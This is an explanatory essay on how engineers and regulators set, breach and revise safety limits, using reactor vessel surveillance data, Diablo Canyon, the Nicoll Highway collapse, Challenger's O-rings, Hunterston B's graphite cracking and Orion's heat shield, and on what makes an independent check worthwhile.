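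For the invented weld, the high measurement exceeds the table's prediction by 68°F, which is more than 2 × 28 = 56°F. Following the staff's example, the operator would use the fitted factor with the full margin and get 149 + 56 = 205°F. "Not credible" then means only that the data are too erratic to justify a smaller margin, not that they can be ignored. The operator could object that the staff had two high results out of six, while it has only one out of two. If so, the operator should look for an error in the second capsule's record, test any spare samples, and plan an early withdrawal of a third capsule.

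The classification also depends on which data the operator groups together. In another staff example, data from a plant's own two capsules met the scatter limit. When the staff added data from five capsules from three other plants, corrected for chemistry and temperature, some of the shifts differed from the fitted line by around 30°F and the whole set failed. There can be good reasons to include or exclude the other plants, but an operator that chooses the grouping after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the classification it wants.

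### Tests that look only for underestimates

In 2010 the NRC added an alternative regulation, 10 CFR 50.61a, for operators who expected to exceed the older limits on embrittlement. Operators can choose whether to apply for it. It comes with a more detailed formula, which also takes account of phosphorus, manganese and the temperature of the reactor's water. The NRC requires operators to compare this formula with surveillance results from the same batch of steel, including results from other plants. Three statistical tests show whether the measured shifts are significantly higher than predicted:

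- The mean test compares the average excess with a limit of 2.33 × σ ÷ √n, where n is the number of results and σ is the normal scatter around the formula. For three results from a weld with more than 0.072% copper, σ is 26.4°F and the limit is 35.5°F.
- The slope test detects an excess that grows with the dose, as it did in VB395.
- The outlier test detects one or two results far above the prediction, even if the others agree with it.

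The newer regulation has no test for scatter in both directions. The NRC explains that wide scatter casts doubt on what the samples can reveal about the steel but doesn't imply that the formula underestimates embrittlement. Under the 1988 guide, data that fail the scatter limit lose some or all of their influence on the prediction, but under the newer regulation, an operator whose data fail a test can no longer rely on the formula alone. It has to review the records in detail, propose new values that take its samples into account, and submit them for the NRC's approval.

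The invented weld example shows a gap in this arrangement. With fewer than three results, the operator must use the formula without testing it, so the 180°F shift would have no effect. Suppose the operator then tests a third capsule, with a fluence factor of 1.2, and measures a shift of 190°F. For simplicity, assume that the new formula predicts the same shifts as the old table.

| Measured shift | Predicted shift | Excess | Excess ÷ 26.4 |
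|---|---|---|---|
| 60°F | 78°F | −18°F | −0.7 |
| 180°F | 112°F | +68°F | 2.6 |
| 190°F | 134°F | +56°F | 2.1 |

The average excess is 35.1°F, so the weld just passes the mean test. It also passes the slope test, scoring about 1.7 against a limit of 31.82 for three results. In the outlier test, the limits for three results are 2.71 for the largest excess and 1.55 for the second largest. The largest is within its limit, but the second largest scores 2.1, so the weld fails and the operator has to investigate. Under the 1988 guide, the low first result would still make all three results not credible. Under the newer tests, it can't disqualify the others, although it did help the weld pass the mean test.

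With so few results, the tests can also miss real problems. A weld whose true shift is 35.5°F worse than predicted at every dose would pass the mean test half the time. A weld with only three results would almost never fail the slope test, however steadily the excess over the prediction grew. The NRC deliberately accepted some of this risk by allowing only a 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, down from 2.5% under the older rules, partly because it considers the new formula better supported. It also argues that an operator who fails a test has few options, all expensive or slow, which is a reason to avoid false alarms but not evidence about whether the steel is brittle.

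The NRC tried the tests on 159 sets of surveillance data used in developing the formula. At a 1% false alarm rate, each test should have flagged one or two sets. The slope test flagged two, but the outlier test flagged seven and the mean test 11. The NRC suggests that some measurements made before irradiation were wrong. Such an error would change all the shifts for a steel by the same amount, which affects the mean test but not the slope test. This explanation is plausible for the group as a whole, but an operator with a failed set would still have to find the error in its own records before using it to explain the failure.

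The NRC also offers a standard correction for a failed mean test. The operator adds to the prediction the part of the average excess above the limit. If three results from a weld exceeded the prediction by 45°F on average, and the limit was 35.5°F, the correction would be 45 − 35.5 = 9.5°F. Electrabel's penalty term for VB395 was much stricter because it added the whole excess.

### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

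Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) operates two reactors at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2002 it removed a set of samples called Capsule V from the vessel of Unit 1. The following year it told the NRC that the results were not credible, and it relied instead on generic data and results from other reactors.

Twenty years later, two campaign groups, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and Friends of the Earth, asked the NRC for a hearing and an immediate shutdown. Their corrected request, in *Errata to Request for Hearing Etc* (2023), is partisan but quotes extensively from letters by PG&E and the NRC. According to the groups, PG&E had calculated that the most vulnerable weld would have a reference temperature of 250.9°F in 2021, when it then expected to close the reactor. The NRC's limit was 270°F.

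The groups relied on Digby Macdonald, a corrosion specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that PG&E had been wrong to discard the Capsule V data, which showed the vessel approaching the limit, and that such a warning called for more testing. He estimated the error in the result at about 10°F either way. The gap below the limit was 19.1°F, not slightly more than 10°F as the groups described it, and subtracting Macdonald's estimated error leaves about 9°F. Under the NRC's definition, the reference temperature should also include an allowance for uncertainty already. Macdonald's figures therefore suggest a small margin, though not a breach of the limit.

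Macdonald also analysed other results from 2003, which PG&E had accepted as credible. He concluded that the vessel could reach an unacceptable level of embrittlement after 43.8 ± 10 effective full-power years, each equivalent to a year at full output. The groups emphasised the early end, 33.8 years, which Unit 1 would reach in late 2023. At the rate implied by PG&E's schedule, however, the central estimate falls around 2035 and the late end in the mid-2040s. An estimate this wide supports Macdonald's argument for new measurements, but it can't show that the reactor was unsafe in 2023.

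PG&E had a reasonable case for its choice of data. Under the 1988 guide, an operator without credible data of its own uses the general model, and the NRC's definition of surveillance results includes data from other plants. PG&E had also told the NRC in 2003 that it planned to test at least one more capsule after Capsule V. Given the staff's 1998 guidance, classing the data as not credible did little harm if PG&E's substitute value was high enough to cover the shifts measured in Capsule V. Otherwise, PG&E should have used the fitted value with the full margin.

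The case for waiting so long for the next result is weaker. PG&E had added four more capsules in 1992, including Capsule B. The letters cited by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and Friends of the Earth show how its withdrawal date changed:

| NRC approval | Planned withdrawal of Capsule B |
|---|---|
| 1992 | after 19.2 full-power years, around 2007 |
| 2006 | after 20.7 full-power years, around 2009 |
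| 2008 | after 21.9 full-power years, around 2010 |
| 2010 | 2012 |
| 2012 | 2022 |
| 2023 | October 2023 or spring 2025 |

In 2008 PG&E said it was considering applying for a longer licence, for which it needed a sample with a dose equivalent to 60 years of operation. Leaving the capsule in the reactor for longer would provide one. The NRC's staff agreed to the delay. They reasoned that Capsule V had been the third and last capsule that the relevant industry standard recommended for the existing licence, so PG&E was not departing from its required programme.

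The groups replied that this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. When the NRC extended Unit 1's licence by three years in 2006, its staff described a programme of four capsules (S, Y, V and B) and checked that the planned withdrawal of Capsule B met the standard. PG&E had cited the additional capsules to support that extension and an earlier one of thirteen years. The groups therefore argued that testing Capsule B on time was a condition of the existing licence.

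The need for a 60-year sample is a technical reason for delay, but it justifies only about a year from the 2006 schedule. A capsule with a higher dose can support predictions further into the future, but by PG&E's own figure, Capsule B would have had a sufficient dose after 21.9 full-power years, or around 2010. Whatever the legal position, a plant that had set its last results aside went more than twenty years without new ones. The 1988 guide has no deadline for replacing data that an operator has found not credible.

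PG&E finally removed Capsule B in April 2025. The NRC renewed the licences of both reactors on 2 April 2026, before the report on the samples appeared in June. According to POWER's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant*, Unit 1 may now run until November 2044 and Unit 2 until August 2045, although state law requires the California legislature's approval for the plant to operate beyond 2030.

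Westinghouse, the engineering company PG&E hired to test the samples, found that Unit 1 would meet federal standards until at least 2045. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a body created by California's utilities regulator, asked the nuclear engineer Mark Kirk to review the work. Kirk had previously been a co-author of the NRC's 2018 report on the statistical tests. KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026) reports that he found the results credible and called them "not a particularly controversial set of data". (KCBX, a local radio station, discloses that PG&E supports it financially.)

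This is good evidence against the more alarming end of Macdonald's range. How far it settles the argument over Capsule V depends on what was in Capsule B. The groups say the capsules added in 1992 contained the shell plate that PG&E expected to be the most vulnerable after 48 full-power years, but not the same set of materials as Capsule V, which included the most vulnerable weld. Results for the plate would not show whether PG&E was right to set aside the weld results.

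At the committee's meeting in October 2026, one of its members, the nuclear engineer Raluca Scarlat, agreed that the plant was safe to operate but wanted more proof that Westinghouse had tested the samples properly, starting with what happened to them after they left the capsule. Operators often ask such questions about results they don't like, but this result favoured the operator. The committee voted for the further review she recommended.

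## What happens when measurements pass limits agreed in advance?

At Diablo Canyon, no rule set how soon new measurements had to follow the discarded ones. Ground engineers have a method that avoids this gap by linking each measurement to an action in advance.

Engineers use the observational method because they know little about the soil they dig in. A few boreholes show the ground at a few points, and the engineers infer the rest. A design for the worst possible soil would waste much steel and concrete, while a design for average soil might collapse. Under the observational method, engineers design for the soil they think most likely, measure how it behaves during construction, and change the design if it behaves worse than expected. The American engineer Ralph Peck described the method and its pitfalls in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil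 Mechanics* (1969). Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, in *What is the observational method?*, notes that engineers can also use it to trim an overcautious design.

Take an invented excavation with a concrete wall on each side and steel struts holding the walls apart. Before digging starts, the engineers:

- predict how far the walls will move in the most likely soil (30 mm) and in the worst soil consistent with the boreholes (50 mm)
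- calculate the movement beyond which they can't show that the supports are safe (80 mm)
- choose trigger levels, which are measured values, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. At 35 mm they measure daily instead of weekly and look for the cause. At 50 mm they stop digging and fit extra struts.

Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering, requires engineers who use the observational method to set acceptable limits before construction, assess the range of possible behaviour, show that the actual behaviour will probably stay within the limits, and plan both the monitoring and the response. But it gives little guidance on which soil properties to assume, so two competent engineers could predict quite different ranges for the same site.

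The monitoring also has to give enough warning for the response to work:

highest useful trigger = limit − (speed of movement × time to respond) − measurement error

If the walls move 4 mm a day, the extra struts take five days to fit and the instruments are accurate to 5 mm, then the trigger can be no higher than 80 − 20 − 5 = 55 mm, so 50 mm is low enough. If the contractor has to order the steel and needs ten days, the maximum drops to 35 mm, and a 50 mm trigger would be too late. The formula also assumes the walls move at a steady speed. Peck warned about progressive failure, in which one part gives way and its load shifts to the next. Movement then accelerates, and there may be no time to respond.

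### Why the limit has to come first

An engineer who sets a trigger before digging doesn't yet know how much acting on it will cost. Once the walls have moved 50 mm, every day of stopped work costs money, and somebody can usually suggest a harmless cause for the reading.

A limit that engineers keep raising also no longer works as a warning, just as a prediction interval widened after the fact fits almost any reading. If they reset the limit to 10 mm above each new high reading, a slowly moving wall can collapse without its movement ever exceeding the limit.

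But passing a trigger doesn't prove that a structure is unsafe. The invented walls still have 30 mm of margin when they reach 50 mm, and the trigger may have been too cautious. Peck's method lets engineers learn from how the ground behaves, so a rule against ever changing a limit would defeat its purpose. However, a justified change can be hard to distinguish from an excuse on paper.

### The Nicoll Highway collapse

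In 2004, a joint venture of the construction companies Nishimatsu and Lum Chang was digging a metro tunnel beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore. At 33 metres, the excavation was the country's deepest in marine clay. On 20 April, about 110 metres of it caved in along with a stretch of the highway, and four people died, according to the Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004).

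The walls had been moving more than the design predicted, and readings had repeatedly passed the agreed review levels. The builder responded with back analysis, which means adjusting a model's inputs until its output matches the instrument readings. It did this twice for the section that later collapsed, raised the limits to fit the new results, and continued work.

Back analysis is a normal part of the observational method, but the committee objected to this use of it. The Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry concludes string of critical design errors caused collapse* (2005), which includes a summary of the final report, reports that the committee found both analyses "geotechnically flawed". The committee warned that a back analysis becomes dangerous once it turns into curve fitting to justify carrying on.

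The original design modelled the clay using Method A. When soft, wet clay is loaded quickly, the water in it can't escape, so the water pressure rises and the clay loses some of its strength. Method A left out much of this effect, so it overestimated the strength of the soil and underestimated the force on the walls.

A model adjusted to match a wall's measured movement can still have the wrong force. Suppose a model predicts a force of 400 kilonewtons (kN) on a strut, which should shorten it by 10 mm, but the clay is weaker than assumed and the real force is 700 kN. The strut then shortens by 17.5 mm. An engineer can reproduce the 17.5 mm by assuming a softer strut and leaving the force at 400 kN. If the strut's connection can carry 600 kN, the adjusted model gives a spare capacity of 200 kN, but the connection is overloaded by 100 kN.

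The Nicoll Highway collapse began at the connections between the struts and the walers, the horizontal beams that spread the load along the wall. The committee found that errors in design and construction had left this support system about 50% weaker than it should have been. That loss uses up a safety factor of two even if the soil exerts no more force than predicted. When the connections on the ninth level of struts failed, the rest of the system could not carry the load that shifted onto it, which is the kind of progressive failure Peck had warned about.

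Accurate force measurements might have exposed the error, which the movement measurements could not confirm or rule out. But the Committee of Inquiry found that the strut load readings, on which the builder and the Land Transport Authority relied heavily, were wrong. The builder also did not take daily readings from the instruments that tracked wall movement at key locations, even in critical periods.

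Modelling was only part of the failure. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that work in that area should not have continued, based on the second back analysis itself. There had been plenty of other signs, including buckling beams and water and soil coming through cracks in the wall. On the last day, the struts made sounds of structural distress for six hours, but nobody ordered work to stop.

The committee recommended that engineers review the design and its assumptions whenever any part of the works passes its design level, and that senior managers stop work until the risk has come down. The Land Transport Authority later required its site staff to immediately report every reading above a trigger value to a committee that included senior staff.

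### A safety factor for damaged O-rings

Two rubber rings sealed each joint between the segments of the Space Shuttle's boosters against the hot gas inside. NASA's design did not allow for the gas to burn the rings at all, so in effect the limit was zero. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger, reported that a ring first exceeded this limit on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers found a burn 0.053 inches deep in the ring after the flight.

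After more O-ring burns in early 1984, an analysis put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that an O-ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. NASA concluded in its problem report that erosion was no reason to delay launches. The new limit left a gap of 0.005 inches between the two figures, with no visible allowance for error in either.

The prediction soon proved wrong. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into the main ring of a nozzle joint, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the backup ring too. NASA's booster manager then imposed a formal launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved before the next flight, but he waived it for each flight that followed.

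In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, criticised the reasoning. Officials had noted that erosion on a flight in January 1985 reached a third of the ring's radius, while in tests a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge that is meant to carry its load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and nobody knows why the crack stopped there, so the bridge does not have a safety factor of three.

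He also examined the model behind the erosion figures. It used reasonable physics to calculate the heat of the gas, but relied on a curve fitted to data to estimate how much rubber the heat would remove. Some of the data lay at twice the curve and some at half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. That scatter alone reduced the factor of three to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain, because it depended on unpredictable holes in the putty that protected the joint.

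The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold would stop the rings from sealing. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and the forecast was far below that. People compared the temperatures of the flights on which rings had been damaged. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference.

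That comparison left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission put them back:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. No earlier flight had launched in air close to 36°F, the temperature at the last launch, so the figures can't show how likely a seal was to fail in that cold. But they were enough to reject the view that cold didn't matter. On the last launch, a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

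The undamaged flights were left out because they looked irrelevant to a discussion about damage. They were not contrary evidence that someone had to discredit first. An operator who records only breaches can make the same mistake.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, had two advanced gas-cooled reactors. Each had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks around the fuel, locked together by keys and slots. Radiation shrinks the graphite, and late in a reactor's life the bricks begin to crack from the slots outward. Enough open cracks could distort the channels in the core and stop control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down, especially during an earthquake.

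ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes two thresholds in the safety case for Reactor 3. The operator, EDF Energy, had shown that the core would still work with 700 cracked bricks, which it called the damage tolerance level and which corresponds to the limit in the invented excavation. EDF intended to operate only up to an operational allowance of 350, which corresponds to the trigger.

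In March 2018, inspections showed that the core had passed the allowance of 350 cracks. British press reports, including the BBC's, put the estimate at about 370. EDF kept the reactor shut and, as NucNet reported, spent more than £125 million examining the core. ONR attributed the excess to induced cracking, which the earlier predictions had not allowed for. When a brick cracks open, it can push on its neighbours and crack them too. EDF added these induced cracks to its model.

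It also reassessed how much cracking the core could withstand. Engineers revised their model of how the reactor building would shake in an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years, and recalculated how far the channels would bend. The damage tolerance level rose from 700 to 1,331.

EDF first used the higher figure for Reactor 4, where cracking was still within the old allowance. In 2019 ONR let that reactor restart for about four months, as World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4* reported. The new safety case gave Reactor 4 an operational allowance of 700 cracked bricks and predicted, with 99% confidence, no more than 467 at the end of the run. The run brought its core to about the condition in which Reactor 3 had shut down. EDF then stopped the reactor and inspected it in January 2020. ONR found that the results there, and at two sister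 reactors at Hinkley Point B in Somerset, were within the model's predictions.

For Reactor 3, ONR had EDF update its forecast with the new observations from Reactor 4. ONR's own advisers made a separate prediction, which agreed well.

| Cracked bricks in Reactor 3 | Forecast after 6 months | Forecast after 12 months | New tolerance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
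| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

After six months the total could therefore be more than twice the old allowance and above the old tolerance level. ONR was willing to accept that because of the breakdown in the rows below the total. Most of the 781 bricks have one crack open by less than 6 mm, and these behave almost like intact ones. The forecasts for more serious cracking were well within the old allowance, at 22 bricks with a single crack open by more than 12 mm (the limit was 100) and about 40 with two cracks (the limit was 180).

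Some of the new evidence weakened EDF's case. While revising its model, the company found that an earthquake would rock the core as well as shake it sideways, and that the keys between the bricks might be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. Overloaded keys could crack more bricks during the earthquake itself. ONR's graphite inspector wanted a firmer answer than EDF had first given. EDF then calculated that an earthquake might add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks, bringing the total to about 150, below the tolerance of 300.

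The inspector also worried that some arrangements of cracks could bend a channel much further than usual. EDF simulated forty more arrangements, for a total of fifty, and found no more outliers. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only outliers that occur in more than about 7% of arrangements. The inspector still thought an arrangement causing twice the usual distortion was plausible, but accepted the case because the margin in normal operation was large enough to accommodate it.

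EDF's decision to drop the operational allowance for Reactor 3 altogether is harder to defend. In an assessment, ONR's graphite inspector described the allowance as an arbitrary limit and saw no loss of robustness, because a large gap remained between the forecast and the tolerance level. This is true, but an arbitrary trigger can still be useful, since it is meant to make people stop and look. In place of the allowance, ONR limited the running time. In August 2020 it approved about six months of operation, after which EDF had to inspect the core and write a new safety case to keep operating the reactor.

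ONR didn't treat the higher limit as a step towards a further increase. Earlier safety cases had shown some margin beyond the tolerance level, but this one didn't, and the inspector thought the method was close to the end of its usefulness. In April 2021, ONR allowed both reactors a last run of about six months each (ONR, 2021). Reactor 3 could run up to a total output of 16.7 terawatt days, the same ceiling as in the safety case it had been operating under in 2018. The station closed for good in January 2022.

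EDF has other reactors of this type, and the same ageing affects their graphite. In 2024 and 2025, it announced closing dates of March 2028 for Heysham 1 and Hartlepool, and March 2030 for Heysham 2 and Torness. Those dates depend on what inspectors find in each core. Hunterston's figure of 1,331 doesn't automatically apply to these reactors, because EDF calculated it for a particular core in a particular building.

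### Telling a revision from an excuse

The new limit should rest on evidence that is independent of the breach. The Nicoll Highway limits came from the same readings that had exceeded the old ones, so higher readings would have produced higher limits. EDF based its tolerance level on calculations of how a cracked core moves, not on the number of cracks inspectors had found. Those calculations could have gone against the company, and in part they did. For the O-rings, the cutting test was independent of the damage in flight, but it showed only how deep a cut a ring could survive. The claim that burns would never get that deep depended on a fitted curve.

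Operation should also stop until someone has assessed the new limit. This keeps people out of danger and the analysis relevant. If an excavation gets deeper every day, a back analysis may be out of date by the time the engineers finish it. Reactor 3 was shut down, so in 2020 it was still in the condition that inspectors had examined. An operator can still be biased during a shutdown. EDF earned nothing from the idle reactor, so it had a strong reason to want a higher limit.

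Finally, the revised model should make a new prediction that could fail, and someone should check it before relying on the model again. A model adjusted to fit a set of readings will fit them whether or not it is right. The O-ring analysis made such a prediction, a maximum of 0.090 inches, and NASA kept flying after the flight of April 1985 refuted it. EDF's model passed its check at Reactor 4, but the check tested only how fast cracks appear, up to about the condition Reactor 3 was already in. The forecast of 781 lay well beyond that, and nobody could test the tolerance level of 1,331 without an earthquake.

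The Belgian reactor case only partly meets this standard. Electrabel shut the reactors down and didn't loosen the limit, but no one separately checked its explanation that VB395 was peculiar.

Where a full check is impossible, the operator can at least keep each period between inspections short enough to tolerate a wrong prediction. If Reactor 3 restarted with 370 cracked bricks, the forecast of 781 meant 411 new ones in six months. At twice that rate, the total would have been 370 + 822 = 1,192 by the next inspection, still below 1,331.

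## Who checks, and what makes the check independent?

When EDF forecast how quickly the graphite at Hunterston B would crack, ONR's advisers made their own forecast. This was independent verification, a check of the safety case by people who did not produce it. Ideally the checkers have their own data, methods and authority, but in most checks they have only some of these.

The weakest form of independent check is a review of the written argument. A careful reader of the invented bridge's safety case might object that the designers treated a twisted cable as a solid bar, but could not tell from the safety case that the drawings gave the wrong area of steel.

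A stronger check is to recalculate the answer with other methods, as Oak Ridge did for the Belgian reactor vessels. This catches arithmetic errors and software faults, but not a wrong input that both calculations use. If the drawings wrongly give an area of 10,000 square millimetres, a second engineer with a better program will also predict a stretch of about 10 mm.

New measurements can catch a wrong input because someone examines the hardware itself, for example by sawing through a cable. For the Boeing 787, NTSB investigators repeated the nail test on a hotter battery and got the opposite result. But measurement costs more, and reviewers need access to hardware that usually belongs to the organisation they are checking.

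The strongest check comes from a body that can withhold permission, because an operator can ignore a reviewer who only gives advice. Even so, a regulator that relies entirely on the operator's figures can approve a wrong calculation.

### How much independence do the rules require?

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, requires a more independent assessor when the stakes are higher. Engineers give each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, based on how often it may fail when needed.

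| Level | Allowed chance of failure per demand | Who must assess it, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | An independent person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent person or department |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An independent department or organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation |

An independent person may work alongside the designers but must have no direct responsibility for the design. An independent department has separate managers, and an independent organisation has separate resources as well. At levels 2 and 3, the more independent assessor is the better choice if the designers have little experience of similar systems, or if the design is unusually complex or new.

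These grades are about management, so an assessor from another company who accepts all the designer's data and assumptions can still count as an independent organisation.

At British nuclear operators, assessors from outside the team that wrote a safety case check it before ONR rules on it. For the most important changes, the operator also consults a nuclear safety committee, which includes members from outside its own operations. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, its licence requires it to tell ONR and give reasons. ONR then makes its own assessment, usually of a sample of the case, and can refuse permission or order a shutdown. Compared with ONR's inspectors, the internal assessors know the plant in more detail and see problems earlier, but they work for the company that loses money when a reactor is idle.

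### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

People working separately can still make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program side by side and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefit was very large, assuming the versions failed independently.

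Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defence problem. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 trial cases, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such cases would have been expected, given how often each one failed. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

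The students hadn't copied from each other. Some had made equivalent mistakes in the logic, and some parts of the problem were harder for everyone.

The factor of ten applies to these students and this problem, and may not hold for bridge designers. A second program could still help. By the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed with it only about 2% of the time. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.05%, so a safety case that assumed independence would have greatly overstated the benefit of a second program.

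### What a second calculation is worth

The same problem affects a second calculation that uses the first one's data or assumptions. If *s* is the chance of an error that both share, and *a* and *b* are the chances of a separate error in each, then:

chance that both are wrong = s + (1 − s) × a × b

Suppose any one calculation has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction.

| Chance of a shared error | Two calculations both wrong | Three calculations all wrong |
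|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 485 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

Even a small chance of a shared error removes most of the benefit of a second calculation, and a third then adds almost nothing. The money is better spent on reducing the shared error. In the middle row, a measurement that removed nine-tenths of the shared error would bring the chance of two calculations both being wrong to 1 in 3,800.

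### What happened to Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule carries astronauts around the Moon and back. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. In December 2022, at the end of the uncrewed test flight Artemis I, pieces of the charred layer cracked and broke off at more than 100 places, which NASA's models had not predicted.

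The public learned how serious the damage was nearly a year and a half later, when NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, published close-up photographs in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). The auditors judged the shield's unexpected behaviour a significant risk to future crews because it might not protect the capsule next time. Although no debris had hit the crew module, the pieces were large enough that they could have made a parachute fail. Three of the four bolts that pass through the shield had melted more than expected. NASA traced this to an error in its thermal model, and the corrected model predicted more melting than Orion's design could tolerate.

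The auditors recommended that NASA make sure it understood the cause before launching a crew. NASA agreed, although its senior leaders had acknowledged that they might never find a definitive cause. An inspector general can publish findings and recommend changes but cannot stop a launch.

The large temperature margin that NASA could cite for Orion's heat shield has the same weakness as the safety factor that Feynman criticised for the O-rings. The space journalist Eric Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that the structure under the shield reached 160°F, against a limit of 500°F. It stayed that cool on a flight where pieces of the shield happened to come off at certain places and times. Until somebody knew why they came off, nobody could say how deep the next cavity would be.

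### How NASA found the cause

NASA took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. Its engineers concluded that trapped gas had cracked the Avcoat. Orion had made a "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then makes its final descent. Between the dips the heating eased, so the char formed more slowly, but the hot Avcoat underneath kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat wasn't permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the outer layer cracked.

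Before the flight, NASA simulated the skip on the ground at much higher heating rates than Orion later experienced. The strong heat produced a porous char that let the gas escape, so the samples performed well. The harsher test therefore hid the fault, although engineers often assume that a harsher test is a more cautious one.

The best evidence for the explanation came from the shield itself. A few areas had been more permeable than the rest before the flight, and none of them cracked. Engineers then upgraded the test facility to reproduce the milder heating, and the cracks appeared. In one test, they heated a block that was permeable in only one half. Unlike Electrabel with VB395, NASA could identify the cause and make the cracks appear or disappear by changing it.

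NASA officials told Berger that one test in 2019 had shown hints of the same damage, but that the result was ambiguous and didn't cause much alarm at the time.

### What the review team was asked to do

In April 2024, NASA set up an independent review team under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director. Hill also sat on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA on safety, though NASA said the two roles were unconnected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion’s Heat Shield* (2024) quotes a NASA statement that the team would independently evaluate the investigation's results to ensure that NASA understood the problem and had corrective actions in place. The team spent about three months reviewing the heat shield's condition, the flight data, the behaviour of Avcoat and the progress of NASA's investigation, and agreed with NASA about the cause.

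This was a thorough review of someone else's evidence. Hill seems to have been skeptical of the plan at first. He told The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to tell NASA it would never work. In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, he says two team members at first strongly opposed flying the shield as built, and that the team then argued over the report sentence by sentence until everyone agreed.

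The public couldn't follow that argument because NASA blacked out most of the report's text before releasing it. The released version showed that the team was unanimous, but not what had changed the two members' minds.

### Keeping the shield and changing the path

NASA had already fitted the same kind of shield to the Orion capsule for Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew. In December 2024, it announced that it would keep that shield but have Orion descend more steeply, so that the capsule would spend about 8 minutes under heat instead of 14 (NASA, 2024).

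Amit Kshatriya, then the NASA official in charge of the Moon programme, explained in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) that the change limited Orion to flying 1,775 nautical miles between entering the atmosphere and the end of the heating. This limit ruled out about half of each launch window.

NASA had also considered flying a second uncrewed mission, flying a mission in low Earth orbit, and swapping in the more permeable shield planned for Artemis III. Kshatriya told Berger that the swap would have required too many changes to the capsules and that NASA was trying to move as quickly as it could. The schedule was therefore part of the decision, which is a good reason to have it checked by people who aren't responsible for the schedule.

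In case its analysis was wrong, NASA tested what would happen if large pieces of the heat shield came off completely. Its engineers heated the composite base under the Avcoat directly, for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. They concluded that the structure would hold and the crew would survive. This is the kind of second argument that Ord and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't depend on the theory about trapped gas. The test doesn't address the auditors' other worry, that debris could damage a parachute.

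### The critics

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat protection for two decades, thought the decision was wrong. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argues that NASA's tool for predicting cracks could not support it. Engineers had calibrated the tool on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, but the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. The tool also predicted only where a crack might start, not how it would grow or when a piece would break away, so he saw no basis for calling its answers conservative.

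His most specific objection was that changing the skip would do little to prevent pieces from coming off earlier in re-entry. According to a chart he had seen in an internal NASA report, 40–45% of the medium and large pieces came off Artemis I in the first period of heating, before the skip. He also said that the Artemis II shield was less permeable than the one that had cracked.

Camarda thought the review team was independent in name only. He says that NASA filled it with people close to the agency and gave it no money for its own tests, and that its leader told members early on that the report could contain no dissenting opinions. Only Camarda makes that last claim, and Hill describes a team that reached agreement through argument. A report without dissent would be consistent with both accounts. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which is separate from the Orion programme, provided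 another internal check by supporting or leading work on material tests and detailed analysis. Camarda says that it too lacked funds for significant testing.

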